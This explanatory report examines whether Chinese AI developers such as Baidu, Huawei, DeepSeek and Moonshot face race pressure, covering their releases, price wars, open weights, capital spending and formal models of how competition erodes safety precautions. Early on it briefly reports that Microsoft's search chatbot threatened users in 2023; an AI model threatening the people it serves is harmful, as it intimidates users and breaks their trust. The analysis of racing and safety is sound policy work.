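# Whether Baidu, Huawei and Other Technology Firms Outside the United States Face Race Pressure in Frontier AI

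## The companies, and what race pressure means

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. In the United States, three companies compete for the top position, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies that build competitive models, including Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, and Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment, phones and chips.

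Race pressure is the incentive to develop or release AI faster, or to spend less on making it safe, because a rival may gain by moving first. Much of the writing about it concerns American developers. When Microsoft launched an AI-powered search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "A race starts today". Within weeks the product's chatbot had threatened users. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) presents the episode as an early sign of a corporate race. American politicians and executives have since pointed to Chinese competition as a reason not to slow down. Whether Chinese companies feel similar pressure, and from whom, varies a good deal from one company to the next.

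### The companies

Chinese developers are broadly either platform companies, which have a large established business besides AI models, or independent labs, which mainly make models and have little other income.

| Company | Main business | Model family | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Search, cloud, robotaxis | Ernie | Its own sales |
| Alibaba | Online shopping, cloud | Qwen | Its own sales |
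| Tencent | Games, messaging, payments, cloud | Hunyuan (now Hy) | Its own sales |
| ByteDance | Douyin and TikTok, cloud | Doubao; Seedance for video | Its own sales |
| Huawei | Telecoms equipment, phones, chips | Pangu | Its own sales |
| DeepSeek | AI models | DeepSeek V and R series | Its founder; since June 2026 also companies and state funds |
| Moonshot | AI models | Kimi | Private investors |
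| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | AI models, mostly for business clients | GLM | Private investors, then a Hong Kong share offering |
| MiniMax | AI models for text, voice and video | MiniMax | Private investors, then a Hong Kong share offering |
| Xiaomi | Phones, appliances, cars | MiMo | Its own sales |
| Meituan | Food delivery | LongCat | Its own sales |

In practice the two kinds are closely linked. Tencent put 10 billion yuan into each of DeepSeek's two funding rounds of 2026, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the American outlet The Information. So Tencent competes with DeepSeek but also profits if DeepSeek does well. Google and Amazon are in much the same position with Anthropic. Huawei supplies some of its competitors. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with it to build systems around its Ascend processors, according to VOA's *US curbs on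 overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

Chinese investors once spoke of six "AI Tigers", independent start-ups with high valuations and plans to train large general-purpose models. Caixin's *China's AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025) reports that two of them have since changed course. 01.AI stopped training such models in mid-2024 and turned to products for particular industries, and Baichuan began cutting back at the end of that year to concentrate on healthcare. Z.ai, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun stayed in. The two departures show that a Chinese start-up can respond to competition by leaving the race as well as by competing harder.

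Companies from outside the AI business entered the market as start-ups left it. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* likened the newcomers to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash each building a language model from scratch. Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025, and Gul reports that within a year they accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent access to models. Meituan's LongCat 2.0, trained entirely on Chinese chips, reached the top three there in June 2026, the month of its release. These figures measure use on a single marketplace, where a cheap model can climb quickly, so they are weak evidence of who has the most capable system. They do show that a delivery company like Meituan can take customers from an AI lab within weeks.

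### From Ernie Bot to the delays of November 2026

Baidu moved first among the big Chinese companies. It opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited testers on 16 March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and to the public on 31 August, after regulators approved it. By the end of the year Baidu claimed more than 100 million users. ByteDance launched its Doubao assistant in August 2023, and by November 2024 it had overtaken Ernie Bot and become the most popular chatbot in China.

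In January 2025 DeepSeek, then a little-known offshoot of a hedge fund, released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. R1 was an *open-weight model*, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it on their own machines. American technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value. The shock was partly about *compute*, the processing power needed to train and run models. Since October 2022 the United States had applied *export controls*, rules that require a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese firms, and it tightened them in 2023 and 2024. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), DeepSeek had managed with the H800, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with the earlier rules.

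In the summer of 2026, several Chinese companies released new models in quick succession. R1 had looked like one company's achievement when it came out. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 17 July (The Straits Times, *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3*, 2026). Ten days later it published the weights for developers anywhere to download and adapt, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Liu's *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (2026), published in a state-run newspaper, reported that DeepSeek, MiniMax and ByteDance all released new models or versions on 31 July. Alibaba followed within days with Qwen3.8-Max.

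*China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) counts five models released in eight weeks, and Fong's *China's AI boom triggers global tech realignment* counts ten from nine companies in 70 days. Releases would probably cluster like this if each company feared the others, but also if the companies had learned the same techniques at about the same time, so the clustering alone is weak evidence of race pressure.

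The pace of releases then slowed. In November 2026 Z.ai missed the planned date for its next flagship, GLM-5.5, and people close to Moonshot warned of longer gaps between its releases, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. Tencent also said that its next model would take longer to train. It had been issuing a major version of its Hunyuan model about every two months, by the count of 凤凰网's *腾讯：受芯片限制，下一代模型训练需更长时间* (2026). One cause was a new American rule that extends export controls to large amounts of computing power in data centres outside the United States, which Chinese firms had been renting. Z.ai and Moonshot were also hindered because Anthropic and OpenAI had become better at blocking *distillation*, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a more capable one.

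### Where the pressure comes from

Definitions of an AI race differ in scope. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) uses a definition from economics, in which companies are in a technological race when the first to develop the technology stands to gain the most, as in a patent race. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a broader definition that covers states as well as developers, and the use of AI as well as its invention. The broader definition better suits China, where most of the companies in the table compete over users and prices at least as much as over inventions.

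Five things can produce race pressure, and a company may face any number of them.

The most obvious source of race pressure is a rival close behind or just ahead. A developer with a two-year lead loses little by testing a model for six months. If a competitor may publish something better next month, the same six months could make the model obsolete before anyone uses it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes companies rushing to respond when one announces a breakthrough, and ending planned safety evaluations early. Chinese developers have an unusual number of close rivals at home, in addition to any in California.

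Established companies also worry about losing the business they already have. If people ask a chatbot instead of a search engine, the search company loses the visits that its advertisers pay for. Caixin describes the Chinese contest as one over "gateways", the apps through which people search, shop, talk and find their way. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, said in February 2025 that "you just cannot stop investing" while the technology moves so fast. *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up* (Lim, 2025) reports his remark alongside Baidu's loss of its early lead. But an existing business can also be a reason to hold back. ByteDance paused the worldwide rollout of its Seedance video generator after Hollywood studios threatened to sue. With TikTok to protect, it has more to lose in court than a start-up does, though the dispute was over the studios' rights rather than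 safety.

The next element is the belief that whoever arrives first wins a prize. The prize may be an ordinary commercial one, such as reputation, data, talent, and customers who would find it a nuisance to switch, or it may be much larger. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, and some people think the first developer to build it, or to go beyond it, would gain an irreversible advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that worry about such an advantage could lead otherwise responsible people to cut corners. This could happen even if the prize is not real. Among Chinese founders, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek is the clearest example of someone who describes AGI as the goal. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that he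 repeated this goal to investors several times before his first outside funding round. People disagree about how many others share it. Gul, for example, thinks China cares more about putting AI to practical use.

Investors can also push a company to race. Z.ai lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 on revenue of 191 million, or about twelve yuan for each yuan earned. A company with such losses has to keep persuading investors to fund its next model, and a well-received release is the obvious way to do it. But the terms of the funding matter as much as the need for it. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports that when DeepSeek first took outside funds, in June 2026, nearly all the investors accepted a five-year lock-up and no voting rights. Liang still held 67.4% of the company after the second round, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek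 founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). His investors have few ways to hurry him, at least until the share offering that DeepSeek may make in 2027, so if DeepSeek races, it is mostly because Liang wants to.

The only investor with a vote in DeepSeek's first funding round was a state-backed AI fund. State investors supplied 2% of the money in that round and about 27% in the second. Xi Jinping and Donald Trump have each made AI leadership a national priority. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects blunt statements from both parties in Washington, including Senator Ted Cruz's "America has to beat China in the AI race". Still, a government that wants its companies to win may also slow them down. Chinese regulators did so with Ernie Bot, which was released to the public more than five months after its first testers got access. The American government deliberately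 slows Chinese companies through export controls.

### What "similar" could mean

The claim that Baidu or Moonshot faces race pressure similar to OpenAI's could mean three things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The claim that these companies face race pressure could mean only that the same sources of pressure are present as in the United States. This is the weakest version of the claim and the easiest to check. Baidu and Google both have a search business that chatbots threaten, and Moonshot and Anthropic both have rivals whose models are within a few months of their own. It would be surprising if no Chinese company met this standard.

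It could mean that the pressure is equally strong. A reasonable way to measure strength is by how much a company would lose in users, revenue, funding or official favour if it held back a finished model for three months of extra testing. A lab that needs to raise money soon might lose a great deal, while Huawei, which would go on selling phones and network equipment, would probably lose much less. No company publishes such a figure, so outsiders have to estimate it from prices, spending, user numbers and what executives tell investors.

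Or it could mean that the pressure has the same effect on conduct: shorter testing, fewer published results, or weaker safety commitments (a developer's public promises to test for, limit or report risks). This meaning matters most for safety, and it does not follow from the other two. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that competition does not always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and customers' demand for reliable products can all change the outcome, and that its effects need to be established in each setting. Two companies under equal pressure may behave quite differently if only one needs a regulator's approval before release.

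Release speed is a poor measure of race pressure, because a company short of compute may be desperate to release a model but unable to finish it. The delay to GLM-5.5 therefore doesn't show that Z.ai has become less worried about its competitors. A company under pressure may instead cut prices, use distillation, or release a model sooner after training ends.

The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still was one, and that the real race to AGI was among companies based mostly in the United States. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he writes in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He was writing before the releases of summer 2026, which make it harder to say that Chinese developers are not trying to reach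 the frontier. But a company can try to reach the frontier without trying to build AGI first, so his argument may still hold. Even if he is entirely right, that rules out only one of the five sources of race pressure. Alibaba could have no interest in beating OpenAI to AGI and still rush out a model because ByteDance was about to release one.

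## A model of how competition lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. The model, which predates ChatGPT by nine years, was meant to show how teams that all fear a disaster can still end up running a high risk of one.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which it cannot change during the race, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The risk of disaster depends only on the winning team's safety level. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

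A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

### Two teams that know each other's capabilities

Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ. Once it wins, its payoff is simply s, so it wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race. The follower looks at the leader's choice of s and can do one of two things:

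- It can stay behind. The leader wins, the outcome is safe with probability s, and the follower gets (1 − e)s.
- It can undercut. To overtake, it needs a safety level just below s − Δ. It then wins, and gets about s − Δ.

Undercutting pays if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The most safety the leader can afford is therefore

**min(1, Δ/e)**

With Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower would get 0.3 by staying behind and almost 0.4 by undercutting the leader on safety, so it would undercut. At 0.4, both options are worth 0.2, so the follower gains nothing by undercutting, and the leader wins with a 60% chance of disaster.

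If e rises to 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2. If e returns to 0.5 and the lead grows to 0.6, Δ/e is 1.2, and the leader can be completely safe.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same result, Δ/e capped at 1, without writing out the inequality. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck help decide the winner and recover the same formula as the role of luck shrinks to zero. They also give the follower's safety level, which is (1 − e) times the leader's. In the first example that is 0.2, the level at which the two scores tie, so the leader cannot add any safety without falling behind.

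In this derivation, only the follower's e matters. A leader with no ill will toward its rival must still cut its precautions if the rival is close behind and hates to lose.

### More teams and more information

To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters a lot and a team gains little by skimping on precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, interprets μ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

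The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1. The inputs are illustrative.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here because they narrow the gap in capability between the best team and the next. With n teams, the gap averages μ/(n + 1), so it is a third of μ with two teams and a tenth of μ with nine. A smaller gap means a smaller Δ and less safety. The exception is when teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and if μ is high enough, adding teams lowers the danger because a weak team becomes less likely to win.

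*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. This finding may fit China better than the original model does, because export controls leave Chinese developers sharing a limited supply of chips.

In the model, letting teams know how close their rivals are does more harm than good when enmity between teams is high. Some teams would see that nobody was about to overtake them and take more care, but a team that discovered a close rival would have a strong reason to cut corners.

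This result is fragile. Even in the original model, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are low. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that it also becomes safer once luck plays a large enough part, because a small cut in safety no longer reliably wins the race. Chinese developers who publish their models' weights are close to the public-knowledge case, in which everyone knows everyone's capability. Whether that makes them less careful depends on how strongly a small lead in capability determines who wins.

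### How long the race is expected to last

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once and the race ends. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race over many rounds. Developers earn some income each round, and the first to finish the last round wins a much larger prize. A developer that skips precautions saves their cost and moves v times as fast as a careful one, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of such a setback is p for a developer that never takes precautions.

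The paper simulates a population of developers who tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. A developer's strategy can be to always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then do whatever the rival did last.

When the race is short, the prize is much larger than the income developers earn during the race. Two safe developers split the prize. Two unsafe developers also split it, and they reach it v times as fast, but each loses its share with probability p. Developers are therefore better off if everyone is safe when p exceeds 1 − 1/v, which is one of two thresholds that matter in a short race.

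But safe behaviour has to spread by imitation, which is harder. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival and half of it from an unsafe one. A safe developer gets half from a safe rival and nothing from an unsafe one. Added across both kinds of rival, the unsafe developer's share is three times the safe developer's, so safe behaviour spreads only when p > 1 − 1/(3v).

For v = 1.5, the thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where every developer would do better if all were safe, but unsafe developers take over anyway. The zone widens with more than two developers, because one reckless entrant is enough to win.

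In a long race, the steady income matters more than the prize at the end. In the paper's main example, with p = 0.6, unsafe developers dominate short races and safe ones dominate long races. The pressure on a company therefore depends partly on when it expects the race to end. Even if two companies release similar models in the same month, one that expects AGI within a few years is in a short race, while one that expects to sell cloud services for decades is in a long one.

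Han and colleagues find that unsafe development raises welfare when the risk of a setback is small. But their measure of welfare includes only the developers, not the people who use the AI or are affected by it. It is therefore a poor guide to how much risk a government should allow.

Real developers may also behave differently from simulated ones. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers play a similar game, in which an unsafe move gained 1.5 steps and a safe move gained one. They set the maximum risk of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90%. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% had no detectable effect on how often people chose the unsafe move, though the researchers had predicted one.

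Players made more unsafe choices when their opponent's last move had been reckless. Players who were behind also took more risks, but that result was weaker and reached statistical significance in only one of the two full analyses. Both findings came from exploratory work after the planned tests had failed, and the players were not running companies. Still, the findings are a reason to doubt that a developer far behind will accept its position, as it does in the 2013 model.

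### A Chinese firm in two races

In this example, a Chinese lab trails the American leader by a wide margin and is almost level with a domestic rival. The numbers that follow are hypothetical.

In the world contest, let Δ = 0.6 and e = 0.5. The American leader can choose complete safety and still win. To overtake it, the Chinese lab would have to cut its own safety below 0.4, for a payoff of less than 0.4. Letting the American company win safely gives the lab 0.5, so it has no reason to cut corners. Even with e = 1, the lab would gain nothing by trying to overtake the leader, though the leader would have to lower its safety to 0.6 to deter it.

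If Δ is 0.05 in the domestic race and e stays at 0.5, the leading Chinese lab can maintain a safety level of only 0.1. The level has changed solely because the lab is competing with a different rival.

A developer usually sells much the same model at home and abroad, so the closer of the two contests limits how careful it can be in both. If this is right, the gaps among Chinese companies are a much better measure of the pressure on a Chinese company than the gap between Chinese and American models. A Chinese lab could then catch up with OpenAI without facing much extra pressure itself, while OpenAI would face a lot.

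Enmity also varies among domestic rivals. Tencent, as a shareholder in DeepSeek, should mind losing to it less than losing to ByteDance. Halving e from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles the safety level a firm can maintain, to 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues suggest shared technology and joint projects as ways to lower enmity, and a shareholding might also lower it somewhat.

The model is useful for the direction of its result, which is that a smaller lead or a greater dislike of losing leaves less room for precautions. Its scale runs from certain disaster to certain safety, and no one knows where a real product falls on it, so the results do not mean that a Chinese chatbot has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe.

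Other models differ on what a firm that is far behind will do. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states deciding when to deploy a risky technology, a weak follower waits unless it catches up with the leader. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also find the greatest danger when rivals are nearly level. But in one case in their preprint, which is about governments rather than companies, the leader pauses for fear of a catastrophe and the less fearful follower takes the chance to overtake. A large gap therefore doesn't guarantee restraint if the two sides disagree about how bad the catastrophe would be.

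### What the models leave out

The formula's biggest omission is that companies usually compete for more than one prize. Alibaba can lose the contest for the best model and still sell cloud services, and a company that loses one month can win the next. Being first also matters less than the formula assumes, since Baidu's early lead with Ernie Bot did not last. Both points suggest that 0.1 is too pessimistic for the domestic contest.

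Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, replace the single prize with continuing profits. Two firms choose how fast to advance, and if either gets too far ahead of what is known to be safe, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Racing is the stable outcome when the risk is low. When the risk is high, racing is not stable and the firms can hold each other to a safe pace. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen. A firm that cares mostly about the near future is more likely to race, which is worrying because a start-up that may run out of money next year has reason to focus on the short term.

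Their model also gives the opposite result to the 2013 model on the effect of information. If firms can hide progress until they release a product, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, each firm chooses only once, so knowing about a rival can only affect that choice. When firms meet repeatedly, this knowledge also lets each firm check that the other is holding back.

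The 2013 model also leaves out copying. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models an established developer and a competitor that uses distillation to get a reasonably good model at much lower cost. Copying has two opposing effects on safety. It shrinks Δ, which lowers safety in the 2013 model, but it also makes a lead less valuable because the lead won't last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* makes the second point about countries, arguing that it is senseless to give up safety permanently for an advantage that disappears in months. A company may still find the trade worthwhile, because a lead of a few months can be long enough to raise the next round of funding.

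The assumption that only the winner's precautions matter does not hold when developers release open weights, because the runner-up's AI model also spreads and its developer cannot take it back. In a version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model where the loser's safety also counts, all developers take fewer precautions because each bears only part of the consequences of its own choice. When nobody knows anyone's capability, giving the winner's and loser's safety equal weight at e = 0.5 lowers the chosen safety level by a quarter.

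*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) measures the risk of releasing a model's weights by how long withholding them would delay each possible misuser. If a rival has already published a model that is as good, the delay may be close to zero, and withholding looks pointless. Several developers who reason this way can each be right about their own release and still, together, make dangerous capabilities available sooner.

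Finally, no one in the 2013 model can stop a team. Han and colleagues include a mild regulator, which may catch an unsafe developer and take away its income for that round. In a short race this penalty has little effect, even if it applies to every later round, because the developer can still win the prize. A state that can block a release can also take away the prize.

Armstrong and colleagues' arithmetic can be extended to such a state by supposing that a regulator lets no one release a model with a safety level below 0.6. The follower can then no longer drop to 0.05, so a leader only 0.05 ahead can choose 0.65 instead of 0.1 without falling behind. This works only if the regulator checks the dangers that matter and applies the same rule to every competitor. A test for politically sensitive answers, for instance, could delay a release for months without changing the model's safety level.

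## Prices, releases and spending among Chinese developers

Chinese developers compete with one another mainly on price, how soon they can release a better model, and how much computing power they can buy. Outsiders can see a fair amount of all three, and much more than they can of testing or safety work, so these are the best evidence of how hard domestic competition pushes each company.

### How one release forces the next

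Most businesses that use a large AI model rent it over the internet and pay by the *token*, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Changing supplier often takes a few edited lines of code and some testing. When switching is this easy, one release can set off a chain of responses:

1. A developer publishes a model that does the same work as its rivals' models for less money, or does it better for the same money.
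2. Customers move some of their work to the new model.
3. Each rival has to cut its price, bring forward a better model, or accept the loss of those customers.
4. Rivals that cut prices earn less on each token, and rivals that bring a release forward spend more on training, so margins fall either way.
5. With thinner margins, each company depends more on its next release to win customers back. When that release comes, everyone else faces the same choice.

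The five models the Los Angeles Times counted in summer 2026 were Z.ai's GLM-5.2, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. GLM-5.2 was the highest-ranked open model in the world when it came out in June. By early August, Kimi K3 was performing about as well as the most expensive American models, and Qwen3.8-Max appeared to match or beat Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's flagship at the time.

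V4 Flash mattered for its price. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, estimated that one complex workload cost $0.03 with V4 Flash and $3.15 with Claude Fable 5, 105 times as much. People began to speak of a "death zone" around DeepSeek on the firm's chart of price against capability. Models in this zone cost more than DeepSeek's for the same capability, or are less capable for the same price. Their developers can match DeepSeek's price or spend heavily on a more capable model. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max all stayed out of the zone by being more capable.

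The ratio of 105 doesn't measure a discount, because Claude Fable 5 is in a higher class of capability than V4 Flash and part of the price difference comes from engineering. Moonshot and Alibaba, for example, built models with more than 2 trillion parameters that use only some of them at a time, which saves energy and computing power. Price lists don't show whether a model is cheap to run or sold below cost. A developer can keep prices low for years in the first case, but in the second only as long as someone is willing to cover the losses.

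Customers can also switch to another developer's model for part of a job. Dermot McGrath, who runs a consultancy in Shanghai, told the newspaper that he has Anthropic's Claude Code draft a plan and then hands the work to DeepSeek's model within the same software. He wouldn't have done this a few months earlier, because the Chinese models were less reliable at long tasks. Anthropic has kept him as a customer but lost most of his token usage.

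Rob Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, describes Chinese AI providers as "trapped in a brutal price war" in which they put market share ahead of profit. He singles out ByteDance for offering "a 99% discount to prevailing market rates". A company that cuts its price by 99% must sell a hundred times as much to keep the same revenue, and needs enough chips to do so.

Falling prices hurt Alibaba less than independent labs because it also sells computing power, which people use more of when models are cheap. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that adjusted operating profit at Alibaba's cloud business rose 121% in the September quarter of 2026, to 8.8 billion yuan, on revenue that grew 53%. In the same quarter, the unit that builds Alibaba's models and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion. Margins are therefore collapsing in the models and apps unit while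 they grow in the cloud business, and an independent lab has no cloud business to offset its losses.

It is harder to establish whether competition brings releases forward than whether companies cut prices, because price cuts are public and changes to planned release dates usually aren't. The Los Angeles Times says that competition among Chinese companies has helped to speed up their timelines. This is plausible, but it is a reporter's judgement, not a record of any company's decision.

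The Chinese government has campaigned since 2024 against *neijuan*, usually translated as "involution", meaning competition so intense that everyone works harder and nobody earns more. The best-known targets are solar panels, electric cars and food delivery. The campaign had not ended the price war in AI by August 2026, when Lea described it. If officials set a minimum price for AI models, race pressure could rise or fall. Developers would have more money for testing, but they could no longer respond to a rival by cutting prices and would have to offer a better model instead.

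### Paying for users

Most people use chatbots for free, so companies cannot attract them by lowering the price and instead spend money on advertising, gifts and cash. Around Lunar New Year 2026, Chinese companies spent roughly 6 billion yuan on winning chatbot users. That is more than four times the size of the entire Chinese market for renting AI models in the first half of 2025, which Caixin puts at 1.29 billion yuan.

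The spending makes sense only if users stay, and they may not. Moonshot's Kimi fell from 36 million monthly users in November 2024 to 9.67 million by September 2025, while ByteDance's Doubao had 172 million by December 2025. Alibaba renamed its chatbot Qwen in November 2025, connected it to its other services and quickly passed 30 million users. Caixin describes smaller companies as squeezed, because the big companies' campaigns raise everyone's cost of attracting users.

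Chatbot developers also keep paying after they win a user. A search engine or a social network can serve one more person for almost nothing, but a chatbot needs computing power for every answer, and more of it for harder questions. According to 饶, Alibaba attributes its AI unit's growing losses partly to the cost of running the Qwen app. The unit's losses have roughly tripled from 3.4 billion yuan in the same quarter of 2025, although they were down from 13.9 billion in the June quarter.

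Tencent may have found a cheaper way to compete by building an assistant called Xiaowei into WeChat, the messaging app that nearly everyone in China already uses. 郑 (2026), in *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*, reports that Xiaowei has 30 million daily users. Tencent's managers expect that offering it to all 1.4 billion WeChat users would cost less per quarter than Yuanbao, their separate chatbot, cost earlier in the year. If they are right, competing for users will become cheaper, but only for companies that own a popular app.

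ByteDance and Tencent compete mostly with each other, but American products add to the pressure on both. Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse in September 2026, and City News Service's *ByteDance Poised to Release AI Agent Beyond Mobile Assistant* reports that ByteDance soon planned a direct competitor, codenamed Spell. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, also said that Xiaowei would at some point become as powerful as Muse.

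### Why developers give weights away

Chinese developers have at least three reasons to let anyone download their models even during a price war, and the importance of each reason varies by company.

One reason to release models openly is to reach more users. A little-known developer cannot outspend ByteDance on advertising, but programmers will try a good free model without seeing an ad for it. Moonshot released its K2 model openly in July 2025, while its Kimi chatbot was losing users. According to Caixin, the company now puts 80% of its effort into basic model research. MiniMax's open M2 model also gained users among developers abroad.

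Open weights also let other companies supply the chips. A developer that keeps its model private has to run every copy itself, and Chinese companies are short of advanced processors. Tencent said in 2025 that a lack of chips was holding back its cloud growth because it was using its chips internally, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*. If a developer publishes the weights, a cloud company in Singapore or Frankfurt can run the model on its own machines, and the developer gains users without needing more chips.

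Foreign customers may trust a model more if they can run it themselves, because they can keep their data on their own servers and the developer can't raise the price or cut off the service. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Los Angeles Times that many countries don't want to take sides between the United States and China. Downloading a Chinese model commits such a country to less than subscribing to one would, though someone still has to check the model for flaws and bias.

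The drawback of releasing a model openly is that other companies can sell the developer's work. Suppose, for illustration, that running a model costs $1 per million tokens, and that the developer must charge another $1 to recover what it spent on training. A hosting company that paid nothing for the training can charge $1.20 and make a profit. The developer can match that price and never recover its training costs, or charge $2 and lose the customers. 01.AI no longer trains large general-purpose models, but it offers open ones to clients around the world.

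Alibaba can bear the cost of releasing models openly more easily, because a business that adopts a free Qwen model may well rent Alibaba's servers to run it. Z.ai and Moonshot have no comparable second business. For them, an open release is more like advertising, and it costs them as much as developing the model.

An open release also puts more pressure on other developers, because they cannot charge much for a worse model once a good one is free to download. 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, says that without Chinese open models, OpenAI and Anthropic "would be laughing all the way to the bank". A Chinese developer that wants to charge for a private model faces the same pressure, and it has many more domestic competitors giving their models away than OpenAI or Anthropic does.

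### What the large companies spend

Companies also compete through *capital expenditure*, spending on long-lived assets, here mostly chips and data centres. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend as much as $725 billion in 2026, according to *ByteDance gets $37.6b loan, Asia’s second-largest in 2026* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put their combined guidance at $720 billion to $740 billion after they published their results in October. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter.

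Alibaba and Tencent reported their results for the same quarter in November. The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* puts Alibaba's capital expenditure at 50.5 billion yuan, up 60% from a year earlier. Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan, more than the roughly 79 billion it spent in all of 2025. Together they spent about $20 billion, less than a tenth of what the four American companies spent.

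The difference is much smaller relative to revenue. Ynet, an Israeli news site, reports quarterly revenue of $127.5 billion for Alphabet and $92.3 billion for Microsoft.

| Company | Capital expenditure, July to September 2026 | Revenue | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) | 271.5 billion yuan | 19% |
| Tencent | 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) | 207.3 billion yuan | 39% |
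| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $127.5 billion | 40% |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $92.3 billion | 49% |

Tencent is thus spending about as large a share of its revenue as Google's parent company, but a single quarter can mislead. In the first nine months of the year, Tencent spent 166.1 billion yuan, or 27% of the revenue it reported. Alibaba's figure moved the other way, from 67.8 billion yuan in the June quarter, about 25% of revenue.

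ByteDance is unlisted and publishes no such accounts, and reports about its plans conflict. In May, Feng (2026) reported in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that the company had raised its planned spending by at least a quarter. Bloomberg later reported, in the article on the loan carried by The Straits Times, that ByteDance was considering spending as much as $70 billion in 2026, more than double its 2025 total. City News Service reports that ByteDance will invest up to $70 billion over the next three years to close its gap with American labs. The last two reports may describe different budgets, or one of them may have the period wrong.

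The comparison depends heavily on how much of the $70 billion ByteDance spends in 2026. If Tencent and Alibaba keep up their recent pace, they will spend roughly $60 billion to $70 billion combined that year. The four American companies would then spend about five times as much as the three Chinese ones if ByteDance spends the full $70 billion, and about eight times as much if it spends only a third of it.

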